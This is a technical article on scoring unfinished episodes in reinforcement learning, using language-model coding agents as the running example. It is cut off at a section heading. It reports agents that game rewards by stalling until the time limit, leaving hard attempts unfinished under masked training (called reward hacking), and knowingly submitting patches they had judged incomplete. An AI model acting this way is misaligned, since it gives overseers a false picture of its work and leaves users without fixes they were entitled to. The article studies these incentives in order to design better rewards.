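# Reward design for unfinished episodes and the incentive to abstain in reinforcement learning

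## How episodes end and what the learner is told

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program attempts a task many times, a scoring rule assigns a number to each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers use the method on simulated robots, driving software and language models that write code or search the web. Choosing the scoring rule is called reward design. The designer has to decide how to score attempts that run out of time, steps or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) before they finish. Under some choices, the program scores higher on average by letting time run out or declining the task than by trying it and risking failure.

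### A coding agent with 100 steps

Suppose a language model has 100 steps to fix a bug in a software project. Each step is one action, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests. The model is the agent, and the project with its files and test programs is the environment. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks the next action. The rule is usually partly random, so in a given situation it may put a 70% probability on running the tests and 30% on reading another file. One attempt at the bug, from the first step to the last, is an episode. Researchers also call it a trajectory or a rollout, according to OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning.

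The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. For the coding agent, it might be 0 after every step but the last, and then 1 if the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests. The rewards of an episode add up to its return, and the goal of training is a policy with a high average return, called the expected return. Many designers also apply a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward more the later it arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a fix on step 20 counts for 0.83 and the same fix on step 100 for 0.37. A reward of −1 on step 100 likewise counts for only −0.37, so an agent can raise its return by putting off a bad ending.

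### Four endings

The attempt can end in four ways. It succeeds if the agent submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) and the tests pass, and fails if the agent submits a patch and any test fails. It ends in a declared abstention if the agent stops and says that it cannot or will not fix the bug. If none of these has happened by the end of step 100, the step limit ends the episode.

Working systems don't always distinguish between these. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a bug-fixing agent much like the imaginary one, with 150 turns and four attempts per problem. Its software logs whether each attempt stopped because the agent submitted, because it ran out of time, turns or tokens, or because the container (the isolated computing environment it runs in) failed to start. The tests then sort submissions into successes and failures. The log has no entry for a declared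 abstention. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) built a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, that lets the agent stop at any time by replying without a tool call. The system takes that reply as the final answer and tests whatever is in the repository. An agent that honestly says it can't fix the bug therefore gets the same zero reward as one that confidently submits a wrong patch.

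A cut-off is the hardest ending to interpret. The agent may have been lost, close to a solution, or stalling (letting the episode run out when it could have finished). Early in training, Song and colleagues found that about 20% of attempts hit a limit. When they tested the code left behind, about 24.3% of those attempts had fixed the bug. They attributed this mostly to underconfidence, as the agent kept writing and rewriting tests and never submitted.

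A high rate of cut-offs alone is weak evidence of stalling, because episodes sometimes reach the turn limit for more mundane reasons. In one harness, about 96% of the attempts by Qwen3.5-4B, the small model that Kim and colleagues started from, reached the limit, often without the required submission command. They had not yet trained the model on any reward of their own, so their reward can't have taught it to use up its turns. A simpler harness raised the model's share of solved problems from 8.3% to 37.2%.

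### Termination and truncation

Research on games and simulated robots has long made a related distinction between termination and truncation. An episode terminates when the task itself ends, such as when a robot reaches the goal or falls over. It is truncated when a limit from outside the task cuts it off. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the standard open-source toolkit for building training environments, gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the car can cross it heading for a crash, because nothing after the line counts. If the finish line truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race continued, losing a little time to stay on the road.

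The distinction between termination and truncation affects how an algorithm calculates the value of a situation, meaning the return to expect from that point onward. The value is zero after a termination, but more reward could have followed a truncation, so many algorithms add their own estimate of that reward, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose the coding agent reaches the limit at step 100 with a half-written patch, and the learning algorithm estimates a 60% chance that it would have succeeded with more time. Bootstrapping credits the final step with about 0.6, while treating the limit as a termination credits it with nothing. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) formalized this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on a simulated one-legged hopper. With bootstrapping, the hopper learned from 200-step episodes to keep going for at least a million steps.

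Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym, reported both kinds of ending through a single flag called "done" and gave the reason in a separate field that most users never checked. In Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the toolkit's maintainers report that in July 2022 they checked the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a common learning algorithm, and found that one of the four handled the difference correctly. From version 0.26 on, the software returns two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers rejected less disruptive fixes because old code would have kept running and ignored the information.

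Whether the coding agent's 100-step limit is a termination or a truncation depends on why the limit exists. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classes a limit that is part of the task as a termination, and adds that the agent must then be able to see how much time remains. If the customer will only ever pay for 100 steps, the limit is part of the task, and a half-written patch at step 100 is worth only what the customer can get from it unfinished. If an engineer picked 100 to save computing time, the limit is a truncation, because the episode would otherwise have continued. Papers on language-model agents tend to say "truncated" in both cases. Song and colleagues let their agent plan for the limit by having the environment report, after every turn, how many steps remain.

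### How scores change the policy

Policy gradient methods are commonly used to train on these scores. The current policy makes a batch of attempts, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score, from each attempt's score to get its advantage. It then adjusts the model's weights so that actions in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and actions in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change. The update depends on the scores and not on what the designer intended, so running out the clock becomes more common if it scores above the baseline.

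Where does the baseline come from? Older methods train a second network to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is now common for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the group's own mean serves as the baseline. In the usual form, for attempt i with reward r_i,

advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

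Suppose the coding agent tries to fix the same bug four times and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because each reward is 0.5 from the mean. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the first and fourth attempts become more probable and the second and third less probable. Song and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean reward of the other three attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3.

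This scheme affects unfinished attempts in two ways. First, it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt. Kim and colleagues, for instance, apply an attempt's single advantage to every token the model wrote. If the third attempt spent 60 sensible steps finding the bug and 40 making no progress, the update discourages all 100 equally. Second, advantages depend only on score differences within the group, so when all the attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in training a model on competition mathematics. If no attempt solves a bug and every kind of non-success scores zero, the update doesn't distinguish an earnest but wrong patch from a hundred idle steps.

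### Six treatments of an unfinished episode

A designer can count a cut-off attempt as a failure, giving it the same reward as a wrong patch, or give it zero. The two choices are equivalent if wrong patches score 0, but many scales score them below 0. Yu and colleagues score a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1. On that scale, a flat zero for cut-off answers would have made running out of room score higher than answering wrongly. Their default was instead a punitive reward for cut-off answers.

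The third option is to penalise the cut-off, and the penalty can start before the limit is reached. In a version by Yu and colleagues, the penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then rises linearly to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that carry out long research tasks, penalises idling, hitting the cap and looping, but only in unsuccessful attempts. It also stops the reward for any valid attempt from falling below zero, so that an attempt that breaks the rules, which scores exactly zero, never scores higher than a valid one. This is sensible, but it means the penalties can only reduce credit an attempt has earned elsewhere, so an agent that has earned none loses nothing by idling.

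The designer can also mask the attempt, leaving it out of the update. *ScienceIDE* (2026) masks attempts that exhaust their budget, under a limit of 50 turns, but keeps their rewards in the group's mean, which still shifts the other attempts' advantages. Song and colleagues mask only the attempts that a container or server fault spoiled. Masking may give an agent that is likely to fail an incentive to reach a masked ending, because that ending can never lower the score.

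A fifth treatment is to grade the partial work. Song and colleagues use forced submission, in which the system submits the repository as it stands at the limit and gives a reward of 0.5 if the tests pass. Kim and colleagues also give 0.5 for correct work that ran into a limit, and zero for everything unsuccessful. The sixth treatment uses bootstrapping to estimate the reward that would have followed. GRPO lacks the value network needed for this estimate, so the treatment is used mainly in simulated control.

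To see how much the choice matters, let the second of the four attempts end in a wrong patch and the third at the step limit. The rewards then lie at these distances from the group's mean, before any division by the standard deviation:

| Treatment of the cut-off attempt | Its reward | Two successes (each) | Wrong patch | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as a failure, failures score 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
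| Given zero, failures score −1 | 0 | +0.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Penalised, failures score 0 | −1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Masked, its zero kept in the mean | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | no update |
| Partial work graded, tests pass | 0.5 | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.125 |
| Estimate of what would have followed | 0.6 | +0.35 | −0.65 | −0.05 |

Moving the −1 from the wrong patch to the cut-off exactly swaps which of the two the update discourages more. With half credit for late but correct work, the update can encourage or discourage that work, depending on the other attempts in the group. The late attempt's advantage is slightly negative here because two other attempts finished in time, but it would be +0.375 if the other three had failed.

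One of these treatments makes not trying worth more than trying when the agent's real chance of success is below the break-even chance, the probability of success at which the two have equal expected return.

Not trying is sometimes the right choice. Pardo and colleagues put an agent on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, and gave it three moves. Each move carried a penalty of 1 point, and standing still carried none. An agent that could see the remaining time went for the nearest goal when it was within reach and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent that couldn't see the time set off for goals it could not reach and lost a point for each step. Similarly, a coding agent whose bug can't be fixed from the files it has would help its user by stopping on step 5 and explaining why.

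Abstention goes wrong in two ways. The agent may abstain at the wrong chance of success, giving up on bugs it would usually have fixed, or it may hide the fact that it has given up. Kim and colleagues tested their finished agent on a standard set of software bugs and describe a small group of failures that came late, from step 80 on. The agent had understood the task and found the right files, but it submitted a patch it had already acknowledged to be incomplete, often after judging the task too hard. The tests record an ordinary wrong answer, and admitting defeat would have earned the same zero under the reward used in training.

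## When not trying has the higher expected return

Suppose the coding agent has a probability p of fixing its bug if it tries. The reward is S for a fix, F for a wrong patch and U for an unfinished episode. To begin with, the agent can only try or stall. Assume that every try ends in a submitted patch, that effort does not reduce the reward, and that a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives.

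### The break-even chance

Trying succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p, so its expected return is

pS + (1 − p)F = F + p(S − F).

Stalling pays U for certain. It has the higher expected return when U is greater than F + p(S − F), which rearranges to

p < (U − F)/(S − F).

The fraction on the right is the break-even chance of success, at which trying and stalling have the same expected return. Its numerator is the return from stalling minus the return from failing, and its denominator is the return from succeeding minus the return from failing.

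| Success S | Failure F | Unfinished U | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With rewards of 1 for success, −1 for failure (F) and 0 for an unfinished episode (U), an agent that can fix 40% of its bugs averages −0.2 by trying and 0 by stalling. Lowering U to −0.5 makes trying the better choice for the same agent. If U equals F, trying is better whenever the agent has any chance of success.

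The break-even chance of success depends only on how far U is along the range from F to S. Adding the same constant to all three scores, or multiplying them by the same positive number, doesn't change it. Scores of 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for a cut-off therefore give the same break-even chance, 0.5, as scores of 1, −1 and 0, so the problem can arise without negative scores. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses indifference points of this kind to check how much risk an agent would accept under a driving reward.

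The p in the formula is the agent's chance of success at its current skill level. Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems at the start of training and could reach 80% with practice. If correct answers score +1, wrong answers −1 and cut-offs 0, it averages −0.6 by trying, so training pushes it towards stalling. It then gets less practice and may never reach the skill level at which trying would score higher than stalling.

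The agent's chance of success is also an average over all the situations it can't tell apart. If half the bugs have a 90% chance of being fixed and the other half have a 10% chance, an agent that can't distinguish them has a 50% chance on each. With a break-even chance of 60%, it has a reason to stall on all of them, including the easy ones. If it could tell them apart, it would do better to try the easy half and stall on the rest.

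### Effort, and attempts that run out of time

Many reward functions subtract a penalty for each action. If an attempt incurs a total penalty of c and stalling incurs none, the break-even chance of success rises to (U − F + c)/(S − F). With S = 10, F = U = 0 and three moves penalized 1 point each, trying has an expected return of 10p − 3, so the break-even chance is 0.3, compared with zero without the penalty.

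The small grid used by Pardo and colleagues had penalties of this kind. A designer can remove the effect by penalizing idle steps too. If the agent in the example loses 3 points over three moves whether it works or waits, the penalties cancel and the break-even chance of success falls back to zero.

An honest attempt can also hit the limit. Let q be the chance that the attempt ends in a wrong patch, which leaves 1 − p − q for running out of time. Ignoring effort, trying is worth

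pS + qF + (1 − p − q)U.

Subtract U, the value of stalling, and the time-outs drop out of the comparison, because an attempt that times out earns exactly what stalling would have earned. What remains is p(S − U) − q(U − F), so trying pays only if

p/q > (U − F)/(S − U).

The left side is the odds of success to failure. With scores of 1, −1 and 0, trying has the higher expected return only if the agent succeeds more often than it fails, however rarely it does either.

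Suppose an agent fixes 10% of its bugs, submits a wrong patch for 20% and times out on the remaining 70%, so its odds of a correct patch against a wrong one are 0.5. With U = −0.5 the required odds are one third, so trying is better, with an expected return of −0.45 against −0.5 for stalling. A designer who compared only the 10% success rate with the table's 0.25 would have predicted stalling. With U = 0 the required odds are 1, and stalling is better.

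### Discounting rewards delay

Discounting can favor idling even when failures and time-outs receive the same reward. With F and U both set to −1, the break-even chance in the table was zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, a failure ten steps from now lowers the return by 0.99^10, or 0.90, while a time-out 200 steps from now lowers it by 0.99^200, or 0.13. An agent that would certainly fail if it tried therefore gains 0.77 by idling until the limit.

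In general, if an attempt ends after k steps and the limit falls after T steps, the break-even chance with a discount factor γ is

(γ^(T−k) · U − F)/(S − F).

With S = 1 and the numbers above, the threshold is 0.43. Discounting alone therefore changes the best policy from always trying to trying only when the chance of success is above this threshold.

To remove the gain from stalling, the designer has to make the distant time-out lower the return as much as the near failure does. That requires 0.13 × U = −0.90, which gives a U of about −6.75 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The right value depends on how quickly the agent can fail. It is −2.73 for a failure after 100 steps and −7.39 for a failure after one step. A designer who wants one fixed penalty has to set it for the quickest failure, which makes it harsher than necessary for all the others.

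Delaying an ending raises the return only if the ending's reward is negative. If F and U are both zero, the agent gains nothing by delaying. Giving each whole attempt a single undiscounted score, as Kim and colleagues do, also avoids the problem.

Pardo and colleagues note that a discount factor of 1 is mathematically safe when episodes have a fixed maximum length, because the return can't grow without bound. They add that practitioners still commonly keep the factor below 1 to prioritize early rewards. In their experiments, removing the discount often caused learning to break down in agents that couldn't see the remaining time.

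### Rewards paid at every step

Suppose the designer of the coding agent gives it a bonus b for every step to encourage activity. An agent that kept going forever would collect b + γb + γ²b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 100b. Even a bonus of 0.02 per step would then add up to 2, so the agent would get a higher return by continuing forever than by collecting a reward of 1 for fixing the bug.

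The 100-step limit reduces the total but doesn't remove the problem. An agent that idles for all 100 steps collects about 1.27, while one that fixes the bug and submits on step 20 collects about 1.19 (0.36 in bonuses and 0.83 for the fix). An agent that fixes the bug early but waits until step 100 to submit collects even more, 1.64.

Simulated robots often get such a bonus for staying upright. Pardo and colleagues report that one of their agents, trained without discounting and unable to see the time, learned to actively stay in place, which secured at least the bonus for staying alive. They also built a small task, the Last Moment problem, in which the agent earns 1 point for jumping but lands in a trap where it loses 1 point on every later step. The best plan is to do nothing until the final step and then jump, so that the episode ends before any penalties.

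A penalty per step has the opposite effect. If the coding agent loses 0.02 per step and receives 1 for a fix and 0 for a wrong patch, with no discount, a fix that takes 60 steps returns −0.2 even if success is certain. Submitting an empty patch on the first step returns −0.02. Idling to the limit returns −2, so the penalty does prevent stalling, but it makes a quick failure the best result. For a 30-step attempt, the agent would need a more than 58% chance of success for trying to have a higher expected return than giving up at once.

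In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues trained simulated jets on rewards inferred from comparisons between flights. A comparison shows which flight is better, but it doesn't determine whether the rewards should be positive or negative, so they had to choose. For a landing task, they made every reward negative, because the episode could end early and an early end usually meant success. For two other tasks, which always lasted 20 steps, they used positive rewards, a choice they call arbitrary. Adding a constant to the reward at every step of a fixed-length episode changes all returns equally, so it can't create an incentive to end early or late.

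Mathematicians study the same problem as a search for the lowest-cost route to a destination when the result of each move is partly random. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability one from every starting point, and improper otherwise. They assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting point. Under a further technical condition, which holds whenever the set of actions is finite, they prove that some proper policy is optimal and that the standard iterative methods lead to it.

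A penalty per step meets their assumption, because an agent that never finishes keeps accumulating penalties. A bonus per step violates it. The common scheme that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise also violates it if the agent can continue forever and rewards are not discounted.

The assumption matters even when finishing is clearly the best policy. In an example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, translated here from costs into rewards, an agent can move back and forth between two places for zero reward, or leave from the first place and collect 1 point. The equations for the values of the two places require only that the first be worth the larger of 1 and the value of the second, and that the second be worth the same as the first. Values of 1 and 1 satisfy them, but so do 5 and 5. An algorithm that settles on 5 keeps the agent moving back and forth forever, because staying appears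 to be worth 5 and leaving only 1.

A wrong patch ends the coding agent's episode just as a fix does, so the theorem does not rule out an optimal policy that is sure to finish but submits a wrong patch. If a time-out also counts as reaching the destination, every policy is proper, including one that always stalls.

### Progress rewards and the leftover at a cut-off

An agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Careless shaping has the same flaw as the bonus per step. Grześ (2017) recounts in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that early experimenters found that an agent rewarded for reaching an area, but not penalised for leaving it, gained more reward by returning many times.

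Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which works like height on a hill. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds reward when the agent moves to a state with higher potential and subtracts reward when it moves to one with lower potential, so without a discount a round trip adds exactly zero. This form is provably necessary in general, because without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

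The guarantee depends on what happens at the end of the episode. Add up the extra rewards over N steps, discounting each by its time of arrival, and almost everything cancels, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The remaining sum is

γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

The starting potential Φ(s_0) is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice of policy. The final potential depends on where the agent is when the episode stops, and Grześ showed that it can change the best policy.

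In his example, an agent chooses between two final states, one worth 0 points and the other 100. The designer has given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, where γ is the discount factor. The 0-point state therefore gives the higher return whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Practical discount factors are nearly always higher than that.

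Grześ points out that a step limit creates many final states, since the episode can stop wherever the agent is. This can cause stalling. Suppose the coding agent's potential is the share of visible tests that its code passes, starting from zero, with no discount. The training software resets the potential to zero when the agent submits but mistakenly leaves it in place when the limit ends the episode. An agent with 60% of the tests passing keeps 0.6 points if it lets time run out. If it submits, it loses the 0.6 and receives 1 or 0. The leftover potential raises both U and the break-even chance from 0 to 0.6.

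The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a cut-off. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it without stopping. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the extra reward on the last move, but found that this only moves the problem one step back, to the potentials of the states just before the end.

Cut-offs with bootstrapping are an exception. Shaped rewards lower the agent's estimate of future reward from each situation by exactly that situation's potential. Adding this estimate at the cut-off cancels the leftover potential, so also resetting the potential to zero would introduce an error.

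### An open refusal as a third option

Now let the coding agent also stop and declare that it won't fix the bug, which pays A. Comparing this with trying works as it did for stalling, with A in place of U. Trying has the higher expected return when

p > (A − F)/(S − F).

Engineers who built machines to recognise printed characters and other patterns faced this choice long before language models, because a machine could pass a doubtful case to a person. Chow set out the best rule for refusing in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty is 1 for an error and t for a refusal, the machine should answer only when its best guess is correct with probability at least 1 − t. For instance, if a misread postcode costs a postal service 1 euro and a manual check costs 10 cents, the machine should refuse whenever its confidence is below 90%. Putting S = 0, F = −1 and A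 = −0.1 into the formula gives the same threshold.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the machine's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A coding agent has the same weakness. If the threshold is 50% and the agent estimates its chance of fixing a bug at 40% when the true chance is 60%, it will decline a bug it should have attempted.

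Most tests of language models give the model no reason to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response when a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. In the formula, A = F = 0, so the threshold is zero and even a wild guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed were graded this way. One of the nine was SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark in which a patch either passes the tests or doesn't.

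They propose telling the model the required confidence t in the question itself. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 calls for a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.9 for a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which would actually give a threshold of two thirds.)

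Much of Kalai and colleagues' argument is for stating the threshold t openly. If a test penalises errors by an unstated amount, a model that abstains often will score better under some penalties and a model that answers more often will score better under others, so no single model is best. If the question states t, one model can adjust to any threshold. Their paper is about tests, but a designer can use the same three scores as a training reward.

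A model may still not follow the stated threshold exactly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports on Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Without an instructed threshold, the model tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%. When given thresholds, it put too little weight on its own confidence. Each additional percentage point of confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold, so if the threshold goes up by 10 points, the model needs about 15 points more confidence to be equally willing to answer. This result shows how one model responds to instructions, and training on the matching reward might correct the problem.

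### Ordering the four payoffs

With no discounting or effort penalty, stalling returns U and declaring returns A, regardless of the chance of success. An agent that can do both therefore does better to declare if U is below A and to stall if U is above A. When it stalls, the designer doesn't learn that it has given up.

The comparison between U and F matters most near the limit. An agent with one step left and a patch it has no reason to trust receives at least F if it submits. If U is below F and the agent can't declare, submitting is better than running out of time, even when the patch has no chance of working. A harsh penalty for unfinished work therefore leads agents to submit guesses in some episodes that would otherwise have timed out.

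The pressure starts even when U equals F. In the Queue of Cars, another small task from Pardo and colleagues, a car can stay in a slow lane, where each move has a 50% chance of advancing it, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of advancing it and a 10% chance of causing a crash. Only reaching the exit gives a reward, so a crash and a time-out both return zero. When the car is one slot from the exit with one move left, overtaking is better, with an 80% chance of success against 50%. With two moves left, it is slightly better to stay in the slow lane first and overtake only if that fails. This succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking from the start (assuming the car stays where it is if it neither advances nor crashes). Their agent learned to adapt its choices in this way when it could observe the remaining time.

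The option to refuse changes the late agent's decision. If A is above F, the agent should declare when its chance of success is below (A − F)/(S − F) and submit when it is above. The table shows several sets of payoffs, all with S = 1 and no discount or effort cost.

| A | F | U | Agent that can declare | Agent that can't declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | Declares below 0.5, otherwise tries | Always submits, even a hopeless guess |
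| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | Declares below 0.5, otherwise tries | Stalls below 0.25, otherwise tries |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0 | Stalls below 0.5, never declares | Stalls below 0.5, otherwise tries |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | Always submits, even a hopeless guess | Always submits, even a hopeless guess |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Tries at any chance above zero | Tries at any chance above zero |

The order S > A > F > U therefore gives an agent reason to try when its chance of success is good, to abstain when it's poor, and never to stall. Swapping F and U, so that a time-out is better than a wrong patch but still worse than a refusal, works equally well for an agent that can always abstain. If an agent lacks that option or hasn't learned to use it, a low chance of success pushes it to guess under the first order and to stall under the second, so the choice of order depends on whether a wrong patch or a missing one does more damage.

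The order of the rewards alone doesn't determine how far apart they should be. Raising A makes the agent more selective. With S = 1 and F = −1, raising A from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, so abstaining has the higher expected return even on bugs that the agent would fix two times out of three.

Discounting can also make stalling better than declaring even when U is lower than A. Suppose A is −0.2 for declaring, U is −0.5 for timing out, and the discount factor is 0.99. Declaring five steps from now is worth −0.19, but timing out 200 steps from now is worth −0.07, so the agent does better by stalling. U would have to be below about −1.42 to prevent this. Setting A to zero avoids the problem, because declaring is then worth zero at any step and timing out with a negative U is always worth less.

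Making U extremely low can lead an agent to submit weaker work early, because honest attempts sometimes run out of time. Suppose a patch has a 50% chance of passing now and would have a 90% chance after more work, but continuing carries a 20% risk of running out of time before the agent can submit. With S = 1 and F = −1, submitting now has an expected return of 0, while continuing has an expected return of 0.64 + 0.2U. Continuing is therefore better only if U is above −3.2. At U = −6.75, the value that removed the gain from delay in the discounting example, the agent does better to submit the weaker patch.

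## What discarding unfinished episodes does to the incentive

A designer who can't settle on a value for U may mask the unfinished episodes instead. Masking still gives an unfinished attempt an implicit value, even though an attempt left out of the update seems to earn neither reward nor penalty. That value can be high enough to create an incentive to stall.

### Two ways to raise the success rate

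Suppose a fix scores 1 and everything else, including a cut-off, scores 0. The agent's success rate is then a product:

success rate = chance of finishing × success rate among finished attempts.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, derive this for a language model that reasons at length before answering. They began training their mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and at first about 40% of its answers hit the limit. If 70% of the finished answers had been correct (a figure chosen for illustration), the overall success rate would have been 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Halving the share of cut-offs would have raised it to 56% without making the finished answers any better.

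When a cut-off answer scores zero even if the model was about to get it right, the model can gain simply by writing less. He et al. tried masking cut-off answers so that training would instead improve the accuracy of finished ones. The risk is that nothing then stops the model from finishing less often.

### What the masked update maximizes

In the earlier example, four attempts at one bug produced two successes, one wrong patch and one cut-off. When the cut-off was masked but its zero still counted in the group's mean, the mean was 0.5. Removing the cut-off from the mean as well raises the mean to 0.67, which puts the successes 0.33 above it and the wrong patch 0.67 below.

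To see what this second version of masking maximizes, let P be the chance of finishing and M the mean reward among finished attempts. Suppose training makes one finished attempt, with reward R, more probable by a small amount ε, and makes unfinished attempts less probable by the same amount. The chance of finishing rises to P + ε, and the new mean among finished attempts is

(PM + εR)/(P + ε),

which differs from M by about ε(R − M)/P. Making the attempt more probable therefore raises M if R is above M, and lowers M if R is below it. But R − M is also the attempt's advantage when masked attempts are missing from both the update and the baseline. On average, then, the update moves the policy in whichever direction raises M, whether or not P falls as a result.

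Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, give the formal proof. Writing π for the probability of an attempt and ∇ for the direction of steepest increase as the model's weights change, they show that

∇M = average of (R − M) · ∇log π over finished attempts.

The result assumes a baseline that equals M exactly. If the baseline is GRPO's group mean instead, the expected update points the same way but is multiplied by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of finished attempts in the group. Both versions leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy.

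An agent that finishes one attempt in a hundred and gets that one right has an M of 100% and a success rate of 1%. Zhou and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a model on open-ended coding problems with cut-off answers masked in both places. The mean reward of finished answers rose while the share of cut-off answers approached 100%.

In the earlier formula, this kind of masking sets U equal to M. A masked attempt doesn't push the policy in either direction, and neither does a finished attempt with average reward, so stalling is worth as much as an average finished attempt. With S = 1 and F = 0, the break-even chance of success is M. Unlike a fixed U, M rises when the agent leaves its worst attempts unfinished, so the remaining attempts need a higher chance of success to be worth finishing.

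### An agent on three tracks

Suppose that each time the coding agent attempts a certain bug, it is equally likely to find the cause, have a plausible guess, or be lost. Its chances of fixing the bug are then 0.9, 0.6, and 0.1, respectively. The agent can tell which situation it is in, and it can finish or let time run out. If it always finishes, it succeeds 53% of the time. This example is calculated from the results above and appears in neither paper.

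In the first case, the designer masks cut-off episodes and leaves them out of the baseline. M starts at 0.53, so the agent does better to stall when it is lost. M rises as the agent stalls more often, and reaches 0.6 once it stalls on 40% of its lost attempts. After that, a plausible guess is below average too. When the agent stalls on every lost attempt, M is 0.75, and it has a clear reason to stall when it has only a plausible guess, which earns 0.6. It ends up finishing only when it has found the cause, and it fixes the bug in 30% of attempts.

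Now suppose the designer masks the cut-offs but counts them as zeros in the baseline. The baseline is then the true success rate, which also starts at 0.53. The agent still drops the lost track, but this lowers the baseline to 0.5 instead of raising it. The 0.6 track stays above the baseline, so the agent keeps finishing it and succeeds 50% of the time.

Without masking, a cut-off attempt scores zero and enters the update like any other. Finishing on the lost track is then better than stalling, because it scores 0.43 below the baseline on average, while stalling scores 0.53 below.

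| Treatment of cut-offs | Tracks the agent finishes | True success rate | Success rate among finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, left out of the baseline | 0.9 | 30% | 90% |
| Masked, counted as zeros in the baseline | 0.9 and 0.6 | 50% | 75% |
| Not masked, scored zero | All three | 53% | 53% |

The treatments rank in opposite orders in the last two columns, so a developer who looks only at the accuracy of finished attempts would pick the worst policy. He et al., whose own runs showed a similar pattern, call the first treatment's result a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits the scoring rule instead of doing the task better.

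Zhou and colleagues also explain why the zeros in the baseline help. The zeros add an incentive to finish, equal to the mean reward of finished attempts minus the mean reward of all attempts. After the agent has dropped the lost track, this incentive is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A plausible guess earns 0.15 less than the mean of finished attempts, so the added 0.25 gives it a net advantage of 0.10.

The number entered for a masked attempt has to match the score for failure. Suppose a fix scores +1 and a wrong patch −1, so the three tracks average 0.8, 0.2 and −0.8. If the designer still enters zeros for masked attempts, dropping the lost track raises the baseline to 0.33. The track with a 0.6 success rate averages only 0.2, which is now below the baseline, so the agent drops it too and its overall success rate is 30% again. Entering −1 for masked attempts gives a baseline of 0 and brings the success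 rate back to 50%.

All of this depends on the agent knowing which track it is on. If it can't tell, stalling removes the same proportion of good and bad attempts and leaves M unchanged, so the first treatment gives the agent no reason to prefer stalling or finishing.

### Which attempts share a baseline

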